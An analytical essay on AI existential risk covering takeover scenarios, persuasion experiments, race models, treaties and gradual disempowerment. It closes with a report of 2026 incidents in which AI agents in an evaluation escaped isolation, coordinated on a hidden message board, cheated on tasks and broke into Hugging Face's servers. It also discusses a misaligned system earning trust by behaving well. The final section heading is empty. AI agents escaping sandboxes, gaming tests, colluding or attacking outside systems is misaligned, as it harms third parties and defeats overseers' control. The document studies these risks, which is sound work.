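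Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might make a system prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts combined, and expand its activities the way people expanded industry at the expense of other animals. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to respond. Or it might manipulate whole nations into giving up control. Copying doesn't necessarily take much intelligence, since a virus has none but can kill an animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can cope.

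### Advantages that don't depend on human faults

Careful people would be much better protected against some of these advantages than others.

| Source of power | What careful people could do about it | What they couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery and blackmail | Refuse, and report the attempt | Very little |
| Neglected security | Fix known flaws and keep vital systems separate | There may be flaws that nobody has found |
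| Rivalry between countries | Cooperate | They may honestly disagree about what to do |
| Deception | Check what the system tells them | Some claims are too hard or too numerous to check |
| Speed | Make the system wait for approval | One person can review only so much in a day |
| Numbers | Limit how many copies run | There are only so many human experts |
| Planning and technology | Forbid projects they don't understand | They may think they understand a plan when they don't |

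A system's speed and its number of copies matter most in combination. If 10,000 copies of a system each thought 100 times as fast as a person, together they would do about 2,700 years' worth of human thinking in a day. Careful people could read only a small sample of it.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, a Nintil blog essay on AI risk, considers how dangerous an AI would be without abilities that sound like science fiction. This AI can't invent exotic technology or redesign itself to become much more intelligent, and it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. But it is fast, remembers everything and plans better than people do. The essay compares it to a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, have as much memory as they want and think 100 times as fast as an ordinary person. Such a company would waste no time on meetings or misunderstandings, and Nintil thinks it could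 threaten humanity if it had long enough.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger just because some of the scenarios sound far-fetched. However, the essay assumes that the developers took no precautions and that the system has an explicitly harmful goal, so it shows less about a system that careful people have watched from the start.

### Persuading people who are trying to be careful

A system that couldn't take what it needed might persuade people to hand it over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive existing AI models are in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes. As a baseline,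 others had a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since in most groups the best one could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, in points above the baseline | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
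| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. In a direct comparison, they improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

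The AI's lead seems to have come mainly from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

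In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI model increased it by about 21 pence.

People should change their minds when they hear good reasons, or they would learn nothing from a superintelligence, so it would be unfair to call these participants gullible. But they were bad at telling good reasons from bad ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it was lying, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Knowing more about the topic helped only slightly. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

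People are limited in how many claims they can check in 14 minutes, but acting on unchecked claims when there is time to check them is a fault, at least if a lot depends on the decision. Careful people could make a superintelligence write briefly and wait between messages, then give its arguments to a separate team to check. They could also wait a few months before making important decisions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

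These precautions might not be enough against a superintelligence. When slowed down, today's models did only as well as the best debaters, but a much more capable system might still win arguments at a human pace, using claims that the checkers would also misjudge.

On the other hand, the study doesn't show that AI could talk people into anything. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary political questions with strangers, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Nintil argues that Hitler's oratory worked partly because many Germans already felt humiliated and angry, and that no amount of skill could have convinced them that only paperclips mattered. This seems right, but a superintelligence wouldn't have to reveal its goal. It could argue for something people already wanted, such as a cure for cancer, that also required giving it a laboratory.

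### Why intelligence might not be enough

A system can be intelligent without being able to get much done. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish intelligence from a system's freedom to act, its resources, its authority to make decisions, and its coordination with people and other systems. Careful people would control these other factors at first, and could, for example, require human approval for anything irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that approval is only useful if the reviewers can refuse and have enough information, competence and time. Careful people could always refuse, but they might not know when they should.

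Physical experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose a project would take people nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. A system that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in about a month and the whole project in about 13 months. If the project instead needed five years of each, the system would still take just over five years, about half as long as people would.

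A superintelligence could save more time by choosing better experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with calculations. The AI system AlphaFold can work out a protein's shape in hours. But it learned from protein shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring, so its calculations still depended on experiments. Careful people could also decide which experiments to allow.

Some events are hard to predict even with unlimited time to think. Nintil gives the example of a perfectly balanced coin, whose flips a superintelligence would predict no better than anyone else. Nintil also doubts that any system could reliably start a civil war through a chain of small, strange actions. A fast system may not need such accurate predictions, because it can watch what happens and change its plan, but it would still need some way to affect events.

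A superintelligence would also need physical resources to overpower people. Nintil observes that an AI system in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything interesting, and that one in seventeenth-century London would also struggle. The world today is much more dangerous in this respect, because people rent out computers to strangers and do much of their business online. Careful people could keep a superintelligence more isolated. They could also guard the few data centres large enough to run it, since it probably wouldn't fit on ordinary computers.

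Even outside its data centre, a superintelligence would depend on human labour until machines could run the whole economy. A system that doesn't age could wait a long time for that, and it could take control of people in the meantime.

These obstacles are greatest at the beginning. A superintelligence that openly tried to seize power from inside a guarded data centre, against people who all wanted to stop it, might well fail. But careful people who built a superintelligence would want to use it to cure diseases and design power stations, and after it had done years of excellent work, they would have good grounds for giving it laboratories, factories and fewer restrictions. A misaligned system could get most of what it needed by behaving well. If people had no way to tell that it was misaligned, they would have trusted it because of a limit on what they could know, and it is hard to see what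 mistake they would have made.

### What conquests and invasions suggest

People who expect a superintelligence to win often compare it to the small groups that have conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with a small expedition in the 1520s, and Francisco Pizarro took the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards in the 1530s.

However, Cortés and Pizarro both benefited from conflicts among the people they conquered. Many of Cortés's soldiers came from peoples who hated Aztec rule, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. A careful humanity wouldn't give a superintelligence the same opportunity. The conquerors also benefited from European diseases, which killed huge numbers of people no matter what they did.

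The British colonisation of Australia is a more worrying comparison. The Aboriginal peoples lived in small, scattered communities, while the settlers had guns, ships and the support of a large industrial society. If those communities had cooperated better, they might have slowed the settlers down, but they probably wouldn't have stopped them. Some invasions even succeed without intelligence. Brown tree snakes reached Guam by accident in the mid-twentieth century and wiped out most of its native forest birds.

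Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember the small forces that won than those that lost. The Norse, who had iron weapons, reached North America about 500 years before Columbus but didn't manage to stay.

A superintelligence would be more dangerous than Pizarro in some ways and less dangerous in others. Pizarro had better weapons than the Incas, but there is no reason to think he was more intelligent, whereas a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning. However, people would create the superintelligence. They could study AI minds for decades before it arrived, choose what it learned and cut off its electricity, while the Incas had no such control over Pizarro. The comparison with conquest therefore fits better once a superintelligence controls its own factories and power supply.

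### Taking over without killing everyone

Taking control of humanity is different from killing every human. A system that ruled forever would cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's broad sense, even if nobody died. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt.

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to supply that explanation. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI system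 could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of the whole species as extinction.

| Scenario | What AI would need to do | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gain control of all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Pandemic | Spread extremely deadly diseases worldwide, and also kill communities that had isolated themselves | A plausible extinction threat, though very hard to carry out |
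| Climate change | Secretly have industry produce a few hundred million tonnes of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | Could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, unlike ordinary climate change |

Humanity could survive a disease that killed 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 would still be alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it acquired that aim, gained control of the relevant physical systems, got people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going without people once society had begun to collapse. They thought it plausible that somebody could build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, so they didn't rule out extinction. But they found that causing it would be immensely difficult and that none of their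 scenarios could happen by accident.

They recommend reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research, but they don't recommend stopping AI development. Careful people would presumably follow all of these recommendations. They might have no nuclear weapons for an AI to seize, and they would probably notice if it produced a few hundred million tonnes of a banned greenhouse gas.

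The study covers what would happen after a takeover in less detail. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had lost control, the system would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It wouldn't have to hide from inspectors or finish before survivors regrouped. This is a strong objection to using the study as evidence that a ruling superintelligence couldn't kill everyone, though it doesn't show that the system would want to.

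### Extinction as a side effect

Critch and Krueger argue that a "prepotent" AI system, one that changes the whole planet and that nobody can stop, could kill people without wanting to, by changing the Earth for some other purpose. People need oxygen, drinkable water, complex food, and suitable temperatures, air pressure and radiation levels. Machines can work without these conditions, and already do so under the sea, in space and on Mars. If a prepotent system kept changing the planet, it would probably make at least one of these conditions unsuitable for people eventually.

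No single change has to be likely for the overall danger to be high. To take invented figures, suppose that people depend on ten conditions and that each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If each of ten conditions people need to survive has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. This figure overstates the danger if the conditions tend to be safe or unsafe together. A system that protected the air because it cared about human life would presumably protect the water too.

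A system that already ran the world might make the planet uninhabitable by expanding its industry, just as people have driven many animals to extinction without meaning to. In RAND's scenarios, by contrast, a system sets out to kill everyone while people still run most of the world.

Critch and Krueger say that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would probably be as deadly to people as an arbitrarily chosen planet. That is plausible, but nobody would choose a system arbitrarily. They accept that the danger depends on how much effort goes into keeping people alive, but leave open how much would be enough. Careful people would make an enormous effort. A system that had learned even a modest concern for human survival might well keep the planet habitable while going wrong in other ways. Human fragility makes extinction likely only if the system is both unstoppable and largely indifferent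 to people.

### Ruling people because they are useful

Even an indifferent superintelligence might have a selfish reason to keep people alive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) assumes a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, seeks resources, and wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it chooses whichever serves its goal better.

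If governments can punish theft, and punishing it is less harmful to them than tolerating it, the system will trade rather than steal. Thompson then considers what happens when the system is too strong for anyone to punish.

| Situation | What restrains the system | What it does if the restraint works |
|---|---|---|
| People can move to territory that a rival superintelligence controls | It would lose their future production | Takes some of the zinc, but leaves enough that they stay |
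| One superintelligence rules everyone | People who lose everything produce less | Taxes them |
| The system has only one chance to take zinc | People produce only what they need for themselves unless it pays | Pays in advance |

The case of a single ruler is closest to what people usually mean by an AI takeover. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything at once, and s what it gets in each later period after people have stopped producing much. Let T be what it gets in each period if it taxes them instead. Finally, let δ, which is between 0 and 1, be how much it values something it will get next period compared with the same thing now. Thompson shows that the system does at least as well by taxing people if

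δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The system then gains more by taxing people than by stealing if δ is above two-thirds. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 in total and stealing is worth 190. When δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that a powerful AI system could be more destructive if it were designed to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested as a way to make AI systems seek less power. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if the system is impatient and people can neither punish nor escape it.

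The model is much more reassuring about extinction than about freedom. Thompson accepts that a ruling superintelligence might enslave people, and says that a patient one would give them healthcare and education if this made them more productive. He counts this as avoiding catastrophe, but by Ord's definition it would still be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control.

The restraints also depend on what the system can force people to do. To make it pay in advance, people would have to refuse to work until it did, as in a strike. Careful people would be unusually good at this, since strikes often fail when individuals go back to work early. But a system strong enough to ignore every government might be able to force them to work.

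A more serious problem is that people might stop being worth keeping. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its computing power for harder tasks. This holds only while people produce more than the system could get by using their resources in some other way. Suppose a person produces zinc worth 5 a year to the system, but machines could produce 8 with the land and energy that keep her alive. The system would then do better to replace her. A patient system would be a greater threat, because it would be more willing to spend years building the machines. Careful people could work harder and waste less, but they would still need food and somewhere to live.

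Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that doesn't need anything people make. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them as a side effect of what it was doing. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, though it is hard to see what they would pay it with.

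## Whether people who each act well could still lose control

People could lose control of their future through many separate decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it, without losing a struggle against a machine. For example, research groups that have never met might make advances that are dangerous only in combination. Competition, a more familiar case, can push developers into risks that none of them wants to take.

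### Two developers who would rather be careful

Consider an example with invented figures, in which two companies, A and B, are each trying to build the first superintelligence. A careful company adds a 1% risk of catastrophe and a hurried one adds 10%. If they work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it is certain to win. The winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

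| | Average gain for A | Average gain for B | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2% |
| Only A hurries | 89.1 | 0 | 10.9% |
| Both hurry | 40.5 | 40.5 | 19% |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does. Hurrying gets A 89.1 instead of 49.0 if B is careful, and 40.5 instead of nothing if B hurries. B is in the same position, so both hurry. Each then gets 40.5 instead of the 49.0 it would have got if both had been careful, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 19%, although neither company has miscalculated.

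This result depends on the odd assumption that a company minds a catastrophe no more than coming second. Suppose instead that each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. A then gains by hurrying only if L is below 450 when B is careful, or below 500 when B hurries. So if both companies thought a catastrophe was more than five times as bad as winning was good, both would be careful even without an agreement. If L were between 450 and 500, each would do whatever it expected the other to do.

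Decent people would presumably consider the end of humanity a far greater loss than that, but they could still misjudge the risk. If both companies believed that hurrying added 2% to the risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, they would hurry unless they counted a catastrophe as a loss of nearly 5,000. They might also think a rival's victory would be terrible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

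### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a more general model. Each of n teams has a capability, c, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

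Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins and has nothing to gain by skimping on safety. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The next table uses their formulas to work out the risk of disaster when µ is 2.

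| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

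In all three versions, the most capable team wins, just as it would if everyone took every precaution, so cutting corners only makes the winner more likely to cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, or agreeing on precautions.

The model also partly supports people who want their own country to race. When all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes both that China wouldn't start a war to prevent such a lead and that the US government would want to use the lead for safety.

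### Agreeing not to race

Developers who race may each be acting rationally, but their failure to cooperate is a collective fault, and the critics who blame people for it are right. A careful humanity wouldn't race if each side could tell that the others were being careful too. But two trustworthy countries might still race if neither knew that the other could be trusted.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, draft a treaty for countries that don't trust each other. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips,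 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer, and inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

The agreement would have to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else might catch up within a couple of years. The researchers accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

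Events in 2026 fit that judgement. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A company can accept evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps require rivals to act together. Rendall and his co-authors list the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who fear losing ground to competitors.

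That fear may be the main cause of the race. Rendall and his co-authors find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. In the same way, a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If fear is the main cause, better information about each other's intentions would make both countries safer, even though the race model implies that information about capabilities can make them less safe.

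Even rival governments have reason to cooperate in some ways, since none wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could share methods of aligning AI for similar reasons. A ban on large training runs may be harder to sustain, because better algorithms will probably make it possible to build a superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. If inspections stopped working as a result, a careful humanity could still keep to the ban, but ours might not.

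Even well-meaning people need to make some decisions jointly. Suppose ten careful teams independently study the same dangerous design, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any team may launch it alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the team with the least cautious judgement decides for everyone. If six of the ten have to agree, the chance falls to about three in a million. Requiring agreement works much less well when the teams all rely on the same mistaken theory than when they make different mistakes.

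### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without a race to a single powerful system, a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that seeks power. In their account, institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. A company can't run without employees, and a government can't collect taxes, fight wars or keep its offices open without the cooperation of a large part of the population. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a major reason to look after people.

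Companies first replace workers with AI, and later the managers who decide what to make and where to invest. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. To use invented figures, if wages pay for 60% of what companies sell, a company that ignores people's tastes will probably fail. If wages pay for only 5%, most companies can do well by selling to each other.

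Culture also changes as AI systems produce more of the news, stories and songs, and keep more people company. Ideas used to spread only if people passed them on, and those that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. When machines create and pass on ideas, harmful ones can spread by exploiting human weaknesses.

A state that taxes automated companies and uses AI for its police and offices might be very efficient, and it could still hold elections. But its citizens could no longer pressure it by striking, refusing to fight or withholding taxes, so it would have less to fear if it ignored the election results.

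These changes reinforce each other. Rich automated companies can pay for lobbying and favourable media. People who spend their days with AI are more willing to trust it with government, and a state that depends on automated companies for revenue has a reason to help them grow. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if everyone survived.

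It could also end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford what they need to survive. Thompson's ruling superintelligence might deliberately replace people to free their land and energy, but in a market, companies could outbid people for both without anyone deciding that people should die.

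Each step toward losing control would look reasonable at the time. A hospital whose AI system diagnoses patients better than its doctors should use it, and one that refuses will lose patients to other hospitals, and perhaps more of those who stay will die. Having every AI system do exactly what its owner wants wouldn't prevent the loss of control, because the owners would still be competing with each other.

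If people owned the machines and lived on the profits, through shares or a tax paid out to everyone, they would keep their spending power after their wages had gone. This would probably slow their loss of control. Whether it stopped that loss would depend on whether they kept control of the state, because property and benefits depend on a state that enforces them, and such a state would need its citizens less than governments do now.

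### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account describes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out most of the ways people push back when technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than the textile workers were. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may also adopt AI more slowly and with less harm than the United States.

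Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But he also concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Resistance may also work less well once institutions run on machines. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and past governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but such institutions would have little need for workers or soldiers. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-assisted security forces to prevent a revolution.

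Resistance is most useful early on, while human work still matters, but that is also when the harm is easiest to dismiss. Differences between countries help only if a cautious country can stay cautious. If automation made its neighbours much richer and better armed, that country would be under pressure to automate too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the argument and knows of no good solution. He thinks the problem would remain even if the world survived the other dangers from AI.

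### When small failures add up

Institutions could also break down, rather than carry on without regard for people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. People already worry about most of these disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and falling trust. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so his account leaves out the accumulative route that Kasirzadeh proposes.

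A calculation with invented figures shows how such damage can go unnoticed. Suppose a city has three independent ways to supply food in an emergency, and each works 99% of the time. All three fail together once in a million emergencies. If cyberattacks, debt and mistrust reduce each to 80%, all three fail in 0.8% of emergencies, which is 8,000 times as often. Someone who checked only one of them would still find that it usually worked.

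This makes a regional disaster much more likely. The permanent collapse of every society seems less likely, since people have rebuilt after wars and plagues, and isolated places would suffer less. Much of the damage also comes from people acting badly, through fraud, attacks and repression. An accumulative catastrophe is therefore much less of a threat to a careful humanity than to humanity as it is now.

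Some accidents don't depend on such faults. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and the backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, while a control-room light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A better check could have caught the closed valves, but Perrow argued that nobody could have foreseen the whole combination or understood it as it happened.

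He thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Other researchers think he was too pessimistic, since aircraft carrier crews run such systems with few serious accidents.

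Large numbers of AI systems that respond to each other at high speed would have both properties. Automated trading was a small example on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. A five-second pause in trading in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Careful people could build many such pauses into their systems and keep regions separate so that a failure in one didn't spread. These measures would sacrifice some speed and efficiency, so a company that adopted them might fall behind its competitors.

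Coordination could make these accidents worse. If all countries adopted the AI system they agreed was safest, a flaw that nobody had found would affect all of them at once. Careful people would do better to agree on common limits but keep several different systems.

### What full coordination would leave

The table gives a judgement about how much of each danger would remain if everyone could make agreements and rely on everyone else to keep them. It also gives the kind of AI each danger requires.

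| Danger | What would remain | AI required |
|---|---|---|
| A race to build superintelligence | Very little, though everyone might agree on the same mistake | The race needs only the hope of a superintelligence, but a takeover at the end needs a system capable of one |
| Gradual disempowerment | The appeal of letting machines do what they do better | AI that is cheaper and better than people at most work |
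| Accumulated damage | Harm that nobody recognises in time | AI much like today's, in wide use |
| Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems | Combinations of failures that nobody foresees | None, though AI can make systems faster and more complex |

Most of these dangers don't require a superintelligence. They are reasons to think AI could be an existential risk even if nobody builds one, so they mostly fall outside the conditional risk.

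Gradual disempowerment is the most serious remaining danger. With no competitors to fear, people could reserve some work for themselves, such as judging trials, commanding armies and deciding how to spend public money. But for each job they reserved, they would give up the benefits of having AI do it. If an AI system could run the health service and save 100,000 more lives a year than human managers, caring people would find it hard to refuse. After 50 years, there might be nobody left who knew how to run a health service without it.

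People could keep the option of taking work back from the machines by training people to do it and occasionally switching the machines off, as long as enough people still understood the work. Any loss of control would be gradual, with no obvious moment to stop, and even careful people might misjudge how much they could still reverse. If they had checked as well as they could, that error would reflect the limits of their judgment rather than a fault.

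A superintelligence would make the problem harder, because its advice would be better and people would understand less of it. It might obey its operators and help them hand over more and more control. If it also cared whether people stayed in charge, it could warn them while they could still take control back, but they would need some way to know that it cared.

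## What incidents and expert estimates attribute to people

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers without being told to. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. In both cases people had made mistakes, but some of the agents had also carried on despite signs that they shouldn't. The incidents are therefore a small test of how much of the danger careful people could remove.

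### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software to decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions.

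The agents had a reason to look for ways to cheat, because many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents tried to cheat instead of giving up. One agent started a message board in a software service that they shared, and others found it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate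 for six days.

The attack did not even help the agents cheat. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that the scorer would reject an answer if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

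Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, then carried on after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

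### Where people went wrong

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and accessing the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents overloaded the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the problem didn't know how important the message board was, and the agents soon built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presented the events mainly as a story of missed warnings.

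The table sorts the main causes that OpenAI identified into faults, limits and unrequested behaviour. The sorting is a judgement, and some of it is debatable.

| What contributed | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Staff let the June run continue, and news of the message board didn't reach the right people | A fault, though easier to see afterwards |
| OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests, as it did in much of its other work | A fault |
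| The test contained tasks that nobody could solve as intended | Partly a fault, since the test's creators had warned of this, but it is hard to tell which tasks are impossible |
| Training had rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted tools | Partly a limit, since nobody can check every task in such large training runs |
| Software contained flaws that nobody had found | Mostly a limit |
| Agents attacked another company, and passed the aim on to each other | Behaviour nobody requested |

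The training problem is a flawed specification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that agents had tried to go beyond their permitted tools more often as training went on. The rewards had encouraged this behavior, though no developer wanted it.

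OpenAI also tested what its missing safeguards would have done. The instructions and surrounding software that it gives customers could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. These results suggest that a more careful company would probably have avoided this attack. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked.

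METR's investigation had other limits. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Careful people could have used a different model and allowed more time, but they would still have needed a machine to help them read it all.

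### Anthropic's three break-ins

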